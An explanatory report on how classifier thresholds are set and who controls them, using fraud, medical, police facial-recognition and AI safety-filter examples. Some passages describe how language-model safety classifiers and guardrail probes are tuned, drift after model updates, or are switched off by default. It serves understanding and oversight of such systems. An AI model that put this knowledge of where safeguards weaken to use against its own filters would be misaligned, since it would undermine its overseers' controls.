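# Who controls classifier thresholds, and why they loosen under operational pressure

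## What a classifier threshold is and what loosening it means

A classifier is a computer model that scores how strongly each case resembles some category, such as fraudulent claims or requests for help with a weapon. The threshold is the score at or above which the organization using the classifier acts on a case. In September 2024 British police chiefs learned that their national face-matching system suggested wrong matches more often for women, Black people and anyone aged 40 or under. They then raised its threshold, which cut the share of searches with a potential match from 56% to 14%. Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the chiefs reversed the change the following month, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads.

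### From scores to flags

Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* uses a spam filter as its example. The model scores one email 0.99 and another 0.51. With the threshold at 0.5, both go to the spam folder. With the threshold at 0.95, only the first does, even though the emails and the model haven't changed.

A classifier flags a case when the case's score reaches the threshold. The flag may lead to an alert, a blocked request, a match on a detective's screen, or a name on a list of targets. A false positive is a flagged case that does not belong to the category, and a false negative is an unflagged case that does.

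The ten benefit claims below are invented. An office opens a fraud inquiry into every claim whose score reaches the threshold, and it learns whether a claim was fraudulent only later, if at all.

| Claim | Score | Truth | Threshold at 0.80 | Threshold at 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | Fraud | Flag (true positive) | Flag (true positive) |
| B | 0.90 | Fraud | Flag (true positive) | Flag (true positive) |
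| C | 0.82 | Honest | Flag (false positive) | Flag (false positive) |
| D | 0.74 | Fraud | No flag (false negative) | Flag (true positive) |
| E | 0.66 | Honest | No flag (true negative) | Flag (false positive) |
| F | 0.58 | Honest | No flag (true negative) | Flag (false positive) |
| G | 0.45 | Fraud | No flag (false negative) | No flag (false negative) |
| H | 0.33 | Honest | No flag (true negative) | No flag (true negative) |
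| I | 0.21 | Honest | No flag (true negative) | No flag (true negative) |
| J | 0.08 | Honest | No flag (true negative) | No flag (true negative) |

With the threshold at 0.80, the office opens three inquiries, and two of them find fraud. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 2/3, or 67%. Recall is the share of real cases that the classifier catches, here two frauds out of four, or 50%. The false positive rate is the share of honest claimants who get a flag, here one in six. With the threshold at 0.50, the office opens six inquiries and three find fraud, so precision falls to 50%, recall rises to 75%, and half of the honest claimants are under investigation. Google points out that all of these measures hold at one fixed threshold and change when it changes, so a buyer can learn very little from a vendor's precision figure without knowing the threshold.

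Lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.50 added claims D, E and F, only one of which is a fraud. The marginal precision of the change, meaning the share of correct flags among only the cases it adds or removes, is therefore one in three. This is lower than the overall precision of 50%, which also includes the more accurate flags made at the 0.80 threshold. Precision does not always fall when the threshold is lowered. At 0.40, the office would also flag claim G, which is a fraud, and precision would rise to 57%. Recall can never fall as the threshold is lowered.

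Four frauds in ten claims is an unrealistically high base rate, which is the share of all cases that belong to the category. Suppose 100 claims in 10,000 are fraudulent and the classifier performs exactly as it did at 0.80, catching half of the frauds and flagging one honest claimant in six. It now flags 50 frauds and 1,650 honest people. Precision falls from 67% to 3%, although the model and the threshold are the same. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is a poor measure when the category is rare. If 1% of cases belong to it, a model that never flags anything is 99% accurate.

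This is why a system that scans crowds needs a very low false positive rate. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, reports that 2,067 of the 2,077 alerts from the Metropolitan Police's live face-scanning cameras in 2024–25 were true, with a false positive rate of 0.0003%. Ten false alerts at that rate imply about 3.3 million scanned faces. Even a rate of 0.1% would have produced about 3,300 false alerts over the same crowds, more than the number of true ones.

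### Two opposite meanings of "loosening"

People who run these systems use "loosen" for two opposite changes. Loosening a fraud detector or a targeting system means accepting weaker evidence before acting, so the system flags more people. Loosening an AI safety filter, the classifier that blocks dangerous requests to a language model, means flagging fewer requests so that the filter gets in the way less often. The first change eases a restraint on the organization, while the second eases one on the user. A report that an agency or a company has "relaxed its thresholds" is therefore ambiguous unless the reader knows what kind of classifier it has.

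"Loosening" can mean flagging more cases or fewer, so this report uses two clearer terms. *Lowering the bar* means any change that makes more cases count as flags, and *raising the bar* means any change that makes fewer count. Loosening a fraud system lowers its bar, while loosening a safety filter raises it. Both terms are defined by the effect on flags because the threshold's numerical value often stays the same.

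A bar that is too low flags many cases that do not belong (over-inclusion), while one that is too high misses many that do (under-inclusion). Some organizations choose over-inclusion on purpose. The AI company Anthropic set its safety classifiers to trigger on some requests it knew were likely benign, so that only requests that look very clearly safe get through. It calls these blocked but probably harmless requests a safety margin, and for its model Claude Fable 5 it made the margin much larger than in any earlier launch. Widening the margin lowers the bar, which users experience as a model that refuses reasonable requests. When they ask the company to loosen the filter, they are asking it to raise the bar.

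### Four ways to move a threshold

An organization can change the threshold, redefine the category, retrain or replace the model, or change what happens after a flag. An auditor who compares last year's settings with this year's will spot a changed threshold but can easily miss the other changes.

The police chiefs changed the number itself, which is the plainest of the four changes, but a threshold has meaning only in relation to one model's scores. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), a test of the British police's face-matching software, warns that thresholds for different algorithms are not directly comparable. A setting of 0.6 on one system may well be stricter than 0.8 on another. Rescaling a single model's scores can also make comparisons between its old and new thresholds misleading. *Explainable and Adaptive Machine Learning for Fraud Risk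 Detection* (2026), a study of digital banking in Bangladesh, recalibrated a fraud model's scores without changing the order of the cases and chose a new threshold of 0.283. The new setting was more cautious about accusing people, even though the number looks lax. Precision rose from 73% to 83%, the false positive rate roughly halved, and recall slipped from 42% to 38%.

The category definition is the set of rules, labels or training examples that determine what counts as a member of the category. Rewriting it can change what gets flagged far more than a small change to the threshold would. When Fable 5 launched, its classifier flagged almost all biology questions, and the system passed flagged requests to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company then added detailed exemptions for benign uses to the classifier's rules, built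 new training data from those rules and retrained the classifier. In its tests, these "fallbacks" fell by about 85%. The announcement doesn't give the threshold before or after the change. Anthropic attributes part of the drop to the classifier getting better at telling benign requests from risky ones, and part to allowing more requests. Readers can't tell from the number of flags how much each contributed, because both reduce it. For its cybersecurity filters, Anthropic has published the categories, from prohibited uses such as ransomware to benign ones such as debugging, with a notice that the classifiers might change over time in response to feedback. That is more than most organizations publish, and outsiders can compare later versions against it.

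Retraining or replacing a model can make a classifier stricter or looser without anyone deciding to change it. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) studied probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity and flag harmful prompts. They set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then updated the language model without changing the probe or threshold. The share of harmless prompts flagged at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons and fell by at least half in one. The largest increase was from 1.01% to 15.12%. The probes' ability to rank harmful prompts above harmless ones barely changed, so a team that tested only the ranking would have missed the problem. This can happen if, for example, an update raises every score by the same amount, which preserves the order but pushes more harmless prompts over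 the threshold.

Customers who use another company's classifier face the same problem when that company changes the model. OpenAI tells developers that it plans to keep upgrading the model behind its content moderation service, so policies that rely on its scores may need recalibration over time. In the forum post *Omni-moderation-latest is way too sensitive*, a developer posting as adharbertwork reported that flags rose from around ten a day to about a thousand after a switch between two of these models, and that a great many remained after the thresholds were raised. This is one complaint, with no count of how many of the extra flags were correct, but random variation is unlikely to explain a hundredfold increase.

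Some teams keep the meaning of a threshold fixed across model releases. *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (2026) describes a method that gives each new release of a detection model its own conversion from raw scores to a common scale. On that scale, a threshold of 0.5 always corresponds to flagging 0.1% of harmless cases, and 0.7 to flagging 0.01%. The calibrated threshold can therefore stay the same even though the equivalent raw score may change with every release. The guarantee covers only the false positive rate, so recall, the share of malicious cases the model catches, can still change.

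An alert cap fixes how many flags a system may produce, usually to match the number of staff. The threshold is then the score of the last case that fits on the list, not a value anyone chooses directly. *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?* (2026) shows that the mix of patients flagged can change substantially while the cap stays constant. The alert list for likely hospital admissions always held the top 20% of patients. Compared with plain retraining, an update that gave the model new data raised the share of admitted patients on the list from 37.8% to 40.6%, but among patients without lab results the share fell from 22.6% to 4.9%. Patients who had lab results had pushed them down the ranking, so in effect they faced a much stricter threshold. Giving the two groups separate thresholds brought the figure back to 22.4% with almost no loss overall.

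Suppression rules work later in the process, discarding certain flags before anyone sees them, such as every alert on a customer whom an analyst cleared last month. Cutting back on review has the opposite effect, because more of the wrong flags lead to action. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the face-matching tests bases its case for safety largely on review: a trained operator and then an investigating officer look at every potential match, and police must find corroboration before acting on it. If a busy force let this review become a formality, more innocent people would come under investigation without any change to the threshold or the software's other settings.

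### Why the setting is a question of values

Many practitioners set the threshold at 0.5. *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2025) calls that practice a convention without a clear principle behind it. A formula for deriving the threshold from the harm assigned to each kind of error has existed since 1975, but someone has to assign those values, and data about the classifier can't determine them. The philosophical paper *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) calls thresholds "value-laden" because anyone who decides under risk has to trade false positives against false negatives, and the threshold reflects how they weigh the two.

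In one medical example, a model estimates the probability that a patient's tumor is malignant, and the surgeon must choose between advanced and conservative surgery. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) explains that at the commonly recommended threshold of 10%, the hospital accepts up to nine advanced operations on patients with benign tumors for each one on a patient with a malignant tumor. At 5% it accepts up to 19, and at 40% up to three for every two. These are upper limits because the ratios describe patients right at the threshold, and patients with higher scores are more likely to have cancer. The ratios also assume that the scores are sound probabilities, so that about one in ten patients scored at 10% has cancer. The paper recommends basing the threshold on medical arguments, which seems right, since the harm of an unnecessary operation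 is not a statistical quantity.

Face-matching scores are not probabilities, so only testing can show how many wrong matches a lower threshold adds for each extra correct one. The National Physical Laboratory ran 3,513 searches for people who were in a database of about 180,000 images and 3,914 for people who were not. At a threshold of 0.90, the software returned the right person in 91.9% of the first group and a wrong face in none of the second. At 0.80 the figures were 99.0% and 2.7%, and at 0.70 they were 99.8% and 32.6%. Lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.80 gained about 250 correct identifications but added roughly 105 searches that returned a wrong face. Lowering it again to 0.70 gained about 28 more correct identifications and added around 1,170 more searches that returned a wrong face. Real searches use worse photographs, and the mix of people who are and are not in the database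 will differ, so a police force cannot simply copy these ratios. It still has to choose a threshold, and that choice will determine how many people it wrongly brings to an investigator's attention for each suspect it finds.

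## Setting the category and the cut-off

A threshold sets how much evidence an organization requires before it acts. Before choosing one, someone has to decide what the evidence should show. A benefits office wants to find "fraud" and a hospital wants to find "patients who need more help", but a model can only learn to predict a label, which is a stand-in already in the records, such as a past conviction or last year's medical bills.

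### From a vague aim to a label

Data scientists use the term "problem formulation" for turning an aim into a label. In *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, Passi and Barocas (2019) describe a case at a large American e-commerce company, where one of them worked on the data science team for six months. A subsidiary, which they call CarCorp, sold car dealers the details of people with poor credit who wanted a car loan. Its managers wanted to improve the "quality" of these leads so that dealers would keep buying them.

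The business team agreed that a good lead was one who brought a dealer business, and then narrowed this to someone the dealer could finance. Dealers had different lending standards, so the plan was to predict which dealer would lend to whom. But few dealers shared their decisions with CarCorp, and the data scientists said they had too little data. Credit scores were the next best option, but CarCorp had them for only about a tenth of its leads, and only as ranges that differed between suppliers. Then the business analysts pointed out that a score above 500 was widely thought to greatly improve a person's chances of getting a loan. The team redefined a good lead as a person with a score above 500, so most of the differences between ranges no longer mattered. The exception was the range from 476 to 525, which included scores on both sides of the cut-off. The models did barely better than a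 coin flip in that range, and the company halted the project two months later.

The 500 is a threshold too, but it is part of the category definition, so nobody would find it in the model's settings. Nearly every applicant had some chance of reaching a lender under the dealer-matching plan, but under the credit-score plan, people below 500 might never have reached one, even if dealers had lent to such people before. Passi and Barocas found that the team never openly debated which plan was fairer. The available data and the price of buying more settled the question. They don't conclude that matching was fairer, since it would have copied whatever prejudices the dealers' past decisions contained. This is one project, which they picked because the work of definition was easy to see in it, though they report similar dynamics in others at the company.

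### Predicting costs in order to find illness

The label can change who gets flagged even when the threshold stays the same. Many American health systems offer extra nursing care and appointments to patients with complex needs, and use commercial software to find those patients. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues obtained one widely used product's scores for 43,539 White and 6,079 Black patients of a large academic hospital, along with their bills, diagnoses and test results. The hospital automatically put forward anyone who scored above the 97th percentile for the extra-care program. It referred anyone above the 55th to their own doctor, who decided whether the program would help. The software did not use race, and its label was the patient's total medical costs in the coming year.

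The scores predicted cost well, and Black and White patients with the same score went on to have roughly the same costs. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Among patients with the same number of conditions, care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less, probably because of barriers to getting care and worse relations with doctors. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker than a White patient to reach the same threshold.

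To estimate how many Black patients the hospital was missing, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a different list. They swapped healthier White patients above the threshold for sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of the list rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) attributes this rise to a change of label, which is a mistake. When the researchers did change the label, they got a smaller effect. They trained three new models on the same patients and looked at the top 3% of scores from each:

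| Label | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Each model does best on its own label, and none does badly on the others. Predictive performance alone could have justified choosing any of the three, yet the Black share nearly doubles from the first row to the last.

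Doctors' review corrected very little of this. The patients who enrolled were 19.2% Black, compared with 18.3% if patients with similar scores had been enrolled at random, a difference well within chance. The manufacturer repeated the main analysis on 3.7 million patients and got the same result. It then worked with the researchers on a label that combined health with cost, which cut the disparity by 84%.

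There were practical reasons to choose cost as the label. The program was partly meant to save money, and Obermeyer told Scientific American that cost sums up a person's health needs efficiently, is available in many datasets and needs no cleaning. No law forbade using it. Such a label can survive for years because it is convenient and a model trained on it performs well in tests that use the same label.

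Criminal justice has the same problem. Developers often treat re-arrest as a stand-in for new crime, but *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that arrests also depend on who reports crimes and where police patrol. Police point systems that count a person's past contacts with officers build this dependence into the score. A fraud office's records of proven fraud cover only the claims someone chose to investigate. If the test data have the same faulty labels as the training data, measuring accuracy won't reveal the fault. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) recommends checking whether the proposed label predicts other outcomes it should predict. The hospital could have done this at any time by comparing the diagnoses of Black and White patients at its threshold.

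### Deriving a threshold from the cost of errors

Some cases inside the category will score lower than some cases outside it, however accurate the model is. CREATE (2022), a security research center at the University of Southern California, makes this point about scores for airline watch lists. Any threshold will therefore produce errors, and the standard way to choose one is to compare the consequences of false positives and false negatives.

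Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the derivation that most later work cites. Let p be the probability that a case belongs to the category. Let C_FP be the cost of a false positive and C_FN the cost of a false negative, and suppose for now that correct decisions cost nothing. If the organization flags the case, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. If it does not flag the case, the expected cost is p × C_FN. Flagging is the cheaper choice, or at least no dearer, when

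(1 − p) × C_FP ≤ p × C_FN

Adding p × C_FP to both sides gives C_FP ≤ p × (C_FP + C_FN), and therefore

**p ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)**

If a missed fraud is ten times as bad as a false flag, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%, and if the two errors are equally bad, it is 50%. Standard learning methods are designed to get as many decisions right as possible, so they use 50% by default. A team that keeps the default is in effect treating the two errors as equally bad.

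Correct decisions usually cost something too. An inquiry takes staff time even when it finds fraud. In the general version of the rule, C_FP is the extra cost of flagging an honest claim compared with leaving it alone, and C_FN is the extra cost of missing a fraud compared with catching it. Elkan warns that it is easy to get these costs wrong by measuring them from different baselines. Suppose a bank earns 1 on a loan that the customer repays and loses 5 on one that the customer doesn't. It should refuse anyone whose chance of default is at least 1 in 6. If an analyst enters the lost profit as a cost of refusing good customers and again as a gain from approving them, the double counting raises the threshold to 2 in 7, and the bank approves some loans that lose money on average.

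The costs can also differ from case to case. In Elkan's example of card payments, the bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent payment and loses $20 by refusing a legitimate one. It earns 2% of the amount by approving a legitimate payment and loses the full amount by approving a fraudulent one. So the bank should refuse a $50 payment when the chance of fraud reaches 23%, but a $1,000 payment when it reaches only 4%. A single threshold for every payment would be too strict for small payments or too lax for large ones, and probably both.

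The popular free machine-learning library scikit-learn includes a tool that tunes the threshold to the gains and costs a user enters, but the user still has to work out what those are.

### Base rates and calibration

Engineers studying electronic signals had published an equivalent rule in 1954. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, apply it to medicine, aircraft inspection and other fields. It works with the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common a given score is among cases that belong to the category than among cases that don't. A score that occurs in 20% of frauds and 2% of honest claims has a likelihood ratio of 10. With correct decisions again costing nothing, the rule is to flag a case when

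**likelihood ratio ≥ (share of cases outside the category / share inside it) × (C_FP / C_FN)**

If 1% of claims are fraudulent and a missed fraud is ten times as bad as a false flag, the required ratio is 99 × 1/10, or 9.9. A claim with exactly that ratio has a 9% chance of being fraudulent, so the two rules agree. The signal-detection version states the base rate separately, while Elkan's includes it in p. Having it separate helps when an organization moves a classifier from one population to another.

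The manufacturers of early HIV blood tests chose thresholds for screening donated blood and did not recalculate them when doctors began using the tests to diagnose people. A false positive in screening wasted a pint of good blood, but in diagnosis it put a healthy person through further tests for HIV. Base rates also differed, from about 30 infections per 100,000 low-risk blood donors to 45,000 per 100,000 visitors to methadone clinics. Swets and colleagues calculate that, with the costs held constant, the required likelihood ratio should have ranged from about 3,000 for the donors to nearly 1 for the clinic visitors. One drug company turned down software that would have let physicians set the threshold for their own patients. Swets (1992), in *The Science of Choosing the Right Decision Threshold in High-Stakes Diagnostics*, had already complained that many practical fields did not appreciate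 even the idea of adjusting a threshold to the situation.

Both rules depend on calibration, meaning that the scores are accurate probabilities, as assumed in the tumor example. Elkan's rule compares the score with a probability, so about 9% of the cases scored at 0.09 must belong to the category. The signal-detection rule works with any kind of score, but someone must first convert the score into a likelihood ratio, which also requires knowing how cases with each score turned out.

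Many models rank cases well but are poorly calibrated. Elkan gives the example of naive Bayes classifiers, a simple and common type whose scores cluster near 0 and 1 even though they tend to rank cases correctly. For these classifiers, he recommends using cases with known outcomes to find the score that corresponds to the desired probability.

Training data can cause the same problem. Frauds are rare, so developers often train a model on equal numbers of frauds and honest claims. A score of 0.90 may be accurate for that mixture. Among real claims, where 1% are fraudulent, a claim with the same score has only about an 8% chance of being fraudulent, which is below the 9% threshold. Elkan gives a formula for this correction, but it assumes that only the base rate has changed. If fraudsters have also changed their methods, the office needs new data.

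A score can be calibrated only to a particular label. The hospital's scores were well calibrated to costs for both Black and White patients, and no further adjustment to fit costs would have revealed the difference in illness.

### What a lower bar adds

An office without calibrated scores can still compare settings by counting errors. Suppose it receives 100,000 claims, of which 1,000 are fraudulent, and has tested two settings on claims it already knows to be genuine or fraudulent.

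| | Setting A | Setting B | Added by moving from A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags | 800 | 3,000 | 2,200 |
| Frauds caught | 600 | 800 | 200 |
| Honest claimants flagged | 200 | 2,200 | 2,000 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 75% | 27% | 9% |

The change to B catches 200 more frauds and adds 2,000 false flags, a marginal precision of 9%. B is therefore worthwhile only if a missed fraud is at least ten times as bad as a false flag. A manager who judged B by its overall precision of 27% would see 2,200 false flags for 800 frauds and conclude that a missed fraud need be only 2.75 times as bad.

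Whether missing a fraud is ten times as bad as a false flag depends on which costs the office counts. If an average fraud costs £3,000 and an inquiry takes £150 of staff time, whoever the claimant is, then missing a fraud is £2,850 worse than catching it. That is 19 times the cost of a false flag, so B is clearly worthwhile. If the office also counts £250 for the late payment and distress that an inquiry causes an honest claimant, a false flag costs £400. The ratio then drops to about 7, and B is no longer worthwhile, even though the model and the claims are the same.

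Even when B beats A, a setting in between may beat both. Suppose a middle setting flags 1,500 claims and catches 740 frauds. Moving from A to the middle adds 700 flags, of which 140 are correct, so it is worthwhile if a missed fraud is more than four times as bad as a false flag. Moving from the middle to B adds 1,500 flags but catches only 60 more frauds, so it is worthwhile only if a missed fraud is more than 24 times as bad. An office that considers a missed fraud ten times as bad should therefore choose the middle setting. This is another form of Elkan's rule, under which the office should keep lowering the threshold until the fraction of correct flags in the next small batch falls to C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

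### Flagging as many cases as staff can handle

Instead of doing this, many organizations cap their alerts. They flag the k highest-scoring cases, where k is the number their staff can handle. The hospital's 97th-percentile rule is one such cap, with k set at 3% of patients. U.S. Bank also capped its money-laundering alerts this way.

Setting the cut-off by how many cases staff can investigate avoids flags that nobody has time to review and a backlog that may hide the best leads among the worst. The method needs only a good ranking, so the scores don't have to be well calibrated. If all errors of one kind are equally bad, flagging the k likeliest cases is also the best possible use of k inquiries. Managers can agree on a staffing budget without first agreeing on how bad it is to accuse an honest person.

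But k, the number of claims the office can investigate, still sets the threshold, and the error rates then depend on how many claims are fraudulent. Suppose k is 800 and the number of frauds doubles to 2,000. Even if all 800 inquiries find fraud, the office misses 1,200, so recall cannot exceed 40%. If frauds instead fall to 100, the office still opens 800 inquiries, and at least 700 of them are into honest people. Nobody chose either error rate, and an auditor would find no change in the settings because k is still 800.

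The argument for k is strongest when the limit on staff is real and short-term. Over a longer period, the number of staff is also a choice, and the cost rule can inform it. In the claims example, expanding from 800 inquiries to 3,000 means 11 extra inquiries for each extra fraud caught. A manager can weigh that against salaries and the harm to honest claimants. An office that investigates only its top 800 claims cannot know this figure unless somebody checks a sample of the claims below the cut-off.

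An organization that knows little more than the highest false positive rate it can tolerate can set its threshold at that rate and accept the resulting recall. It can also use two thresholds. Swets and colleagues describe how American law schools presume that applicants above one score will get in and that applicants below a lower score won't, and admissions staff spend most of their time on the people in between. This puts human judgment where the score is least informative. It also lets a school control the workload by widening or narrowing the middle band, so pressure on staff time can still move the thresholds.

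### When nobody can measure the costs

The common objection to the cost rule is that its inputs don't exist. Fraud losses can be roughly priced, but the harm of going months without benefits during a mistaken inquiry mostly can't. Elkan (2001), in *How to deal with the case when one class is rare?*, acknowledges that in many applications both the costs and the probabilities are unknown for new cases and have to be estimated.

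To apply the rule, the office needs to know only how bad the two errors are relative to each other, not what either is worth in pounds, and a rough ratio is often enough. To choose between A and B, it only has to know whether a missed fraud is more or less than ten times as bad as a false flag.

An office that declines to state a ratio also has one, as the thresholds for tumor surgery showed. With calibrated scores, a threshold of t makes sense only if a missed case is (1 − t)/t times as bad as a false flag. At 0.80 that is a quarter, so an office that keeps its threshold there is acting as if one false accusation were as bad as four missed frauds. If the office doesn't believe that, it can tell the threshold is wrong without measuring any costs. Kaivanto and Steel (2019) show that setting a threshold sensibly requires information about the base rate as well as values.

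Letting each person set their own threshold has a poor record. In the 1970s the U.S. Air Force took the same 149 metal specimens to 17 bases and had technicians inspect them for cracks, a job on which lives depend. Among the 121 who used ultrasound, some raised almost no false alarms and others raised them on nearly every uncracked specimen. The technicians also differed in skill, but Swets and colleagues interpreted the spread as a total lack of control over thresholds.

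Part of the objection still holds. The two errors usually fall on different people: the agency saves money when it catches a fraud, while the person investigated by mistake goes without an income during the inquiry. A single ratio hides this. Someone can also choose the ratio to justify a threshold they already wanted, and stating it to two decimal places will make it look like a finding. Giving a range is more honest and often enough to decide. An office that puts the ratio between 3 and 8 can reject setting B without further argument. One that puts it between 5 and 20 can't decide by calculation, so somebody has to decide whose losses count.

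## Who holds the setting

Whoever can change a classifier's threshold in effect decides whose losses count. At least seven parties can have this control, and each knows something the others don't.

| Holder | What it knows best | Which errors cost it something |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | How the model scores cases across many customers | Errors that lose a sale or reach the news |
| Engineer | Test results, and how a small change affects the number of flags | Errors that colleagues trace to the model |
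| Operations manager | How many flags staff can review, and how carefully they do it | False positives that waste staff time |
| Customer organization | Its own cases, and what happens after a flag | Complaints, and any losses from missed cases that fall on it |
| Senior official or commander | The current threat and the budget | Misses or wrongful accusations that become scandals |
| Regulator | How organizations compare with each other and with the law | Neither kind directly, though it may take blame for failing to notice |
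| Legislature | What the public will accept | Neither kind directly, except at elections |

No row belongs to the person whom the system flags by mistake, who often pays more for that error than anyone in the table.

Nearly all seven have had some part in the use of live facial recognition by British police. Police mount cameras on a van or a lamppost, and software compares each passer-by with a watchlist of people they want to find. When a face's similarity score reaches the threshold, an officer nearby receives an alert, compares the two pictures and decides whether to stop the person. POST counted 13 of the 43 forces in England and Wales using the technology in March 2026, and no law specifies what threshold they must use.

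### Vendors and customers

The argument for letting a vendor choose the default threshold is that the vendor has usually seen its model run on far more cases than any one customer has, and a customer with no test data has little other basis for choosing one. But the default applies to every customer who doesn't change it, whatever their cases look like. This is how doctors came to diagnose HIV with thresholds meant for screening donated blood.

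Google's Gemini API rates how likely each request and reply is to be harmful, in categories such as harassment and dangerous content, and lets the developer choose the rating at which it blocks. For earlier models, it blocked anything rated medium or high by default. When Google released new versions of Gemini 1.5 in September 2024, it said it would no longer apply these filters by default, so that developers could choose for themselves. In late 2025, its documentation listed the filters as off by default for newer models. Developers could turn them on, but could not change a separate set of protections, such as those against material that endangers children.

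Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service rates content by severity instead. In both 2023 and 2025, it blocked medium- and high-severity content by default in four categories: hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. By 2025, customers could make the filter stricter or relax it to block only high-severity content, but they needed Microsoft's approval to turn it off.

Google's change raised the threshold for blocking for every developer who had never opened the settings and who moved to the new models. Those developers made no decision about filtering, and an auditor who looked only at their code would find no change. The case for leaving the choice to developers is that a company making a homework helper for children and one making a tool for crime novelists need different filters, and each knows its users better than Google does. That case is weaker when the harm falls on a third party, because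 the developer then loses little by turning the filter off. Microsoft's approval rule and Google's fixed protections both keep some control with the vendor.

Companies such as NEC, Cognitec and Idemia supply police forces with facial recognition software, but the Home Office's guide *Police use of facial recognition* (2025) leaves it to the police, as users, to balance missed suspects against wrong matches "according to operational circumstances". The police must also take into account their duty to treat everyone fairly and equally.

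### Engineers and operations managers

Within the organization, an engineer can estimate how many alerts lowering the threshold from 0.64 to 0.60 would add, which few commanders could do. Engineers also have a good reason to want the power to change it. After a model update like those Shire and Kim tested, somebody may have to reset the threshold just to restore the old error rate, and reopening a policy debate each time would make little sense.

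An engineer has no special knowledge of how many innocent people the police may reasonably stop. CarCorp's team answered a similar question about borrowers based on the data it had.

One solution is to split the decision. A senior official sets the error rate, for example no more than one false alert in 100,000 faces, and an engineer finds the threshold that achieves it on the current model. The official's rule still makes sense after a software update, when a fixed threshold of 0.64 may no longer suit the new model. Because the rule doesn't limit how many wanted people the system misses, the official also needs to say what recall is acceptable and what to do if the model can't meet both targets.

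An operations manager knows whether staff study each flag or just click through them, and a sensible threshold has to account for that. But managers see some kinds of error more than others. In a fraud office, the manager sees false positives every day, while a missed fraud may never come to light. A detective unit that depends on leads has the opposite bias, as British police forces showed when they complained about the higher threshold for retrospective searches. Managers should have a say in how many flags their staff can handle, but I don't think this means they should set the threshold alone.

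### Commanders and local settings

According to PoliticsHome's *Home Office Not Monitoring How Police Use Live Facial Recognition*, written before the government opened a consultation in December 2025, most forces used a threshold of 0.64 with an algorithm that the National Physical Laboratory had tested. Essex and Suffolk used a different algorithm at 0.55, which they said followed testing by the University of Cambridge. Essex had recorded one false match and Suffolk none, though Suffolk had used the system only twice. Scores from different algorithms are not comparable, so the lower number doesn't show that these two forces accepted weaker matches.

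Essex later paused its deployments. Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition* reports that the force had commissioned two studies of possible bias, which reached different conclusions, and was working with its supplier, Corsight AI, to change the software and the force's procedures.

Local policies also differ on exceptions. South Wales Police allows a threshold below 0.64 only if the application for a deployment includes "a full rationale". Suffolk lets the authorizing officer go below 0.55 in a justified case. The force's example, PoliticsHome reports, is a search for suspects immediately after a terrorist attack, when the continuing danger to the public might justify a lower setting.

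Suffolk has a point under the cost rule, since missing a suspect is far worse just after an attack. The commander is also the person most likely to learn of the danger in time to act. But a lower threshold applies to everyone on the watchlist, including people wanted for much less serious offenses. With 18,000 faces on the list, the software has 18,000 chances to mistake each passer-by for someone on it. A commander looking for three attackers could load only their pictures and then lower the threshold considerably without producing many false alerts.

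The Home Office keeps no record of the settings that forces use. A source there told PoliticsHome that the information was already on the forces' websites. This is true for London, where the Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists the minimum threshold for each deployment. The threshold was 0.64 at all of the more than 200 deployments between January and early September. A central record would still be useful, because anyone who wants to know whether some force made an exception last month has to check every force's website, and the exception would not appear if that force publishes only its usual setting.

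### What the London figures show

The Metropolitan Police's 2,067 true alerts out of 2,077 in 2024–25 are the best-known evidence that police have chosen their thresholds well. The force's annual report, quoted by Biometric Update, says it had used a threshold of 0.64 since July 2024, although POST gives the threshold as 0.6. The reporting year began that September, so the alert figures almost certainly describe the stricter setting, and a force that wanted to use 0.6 could not rely on them.

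The police figures show very high precision, at 99.5%, and few false alerts for the size of the crowds. In the National Physical Laboratory's 2023 test, the false alert rate was at worst one in 6,000 passers-by with a watchlist of 10,000 images. At that rate, 3 million faces would have produced about 500 false alerts, but the police counted ten. According to the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025), officers did not stop four of the ten people, spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each and arrested none.

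The alert totals are enough to calculate precision but not recall, because they don't show how many wanted people walked past without an alert. In the same laboratory test, the algorithm recognized 89% of the people on the watchlist. If it did equally well on London's streets, the police missed about 255 people while finding 2,067, but crowds, poor light and covered faces could make the number missed higher.

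They also don't show whether 0.64 is the right setting. To judge that, the police would need to know how many alerts a threshold of 0.60 would have added and how many of those would have been correct. They can't check, because the system immediately deletes the biometric data of anyone who doesn't match. This protects the privacy of millions of people, and I think it is worth the loss of information. With the data deleted, a force can measure its misses only in a separate test, for example by putting volunteers on a watchlist and having them walk past the cameras.

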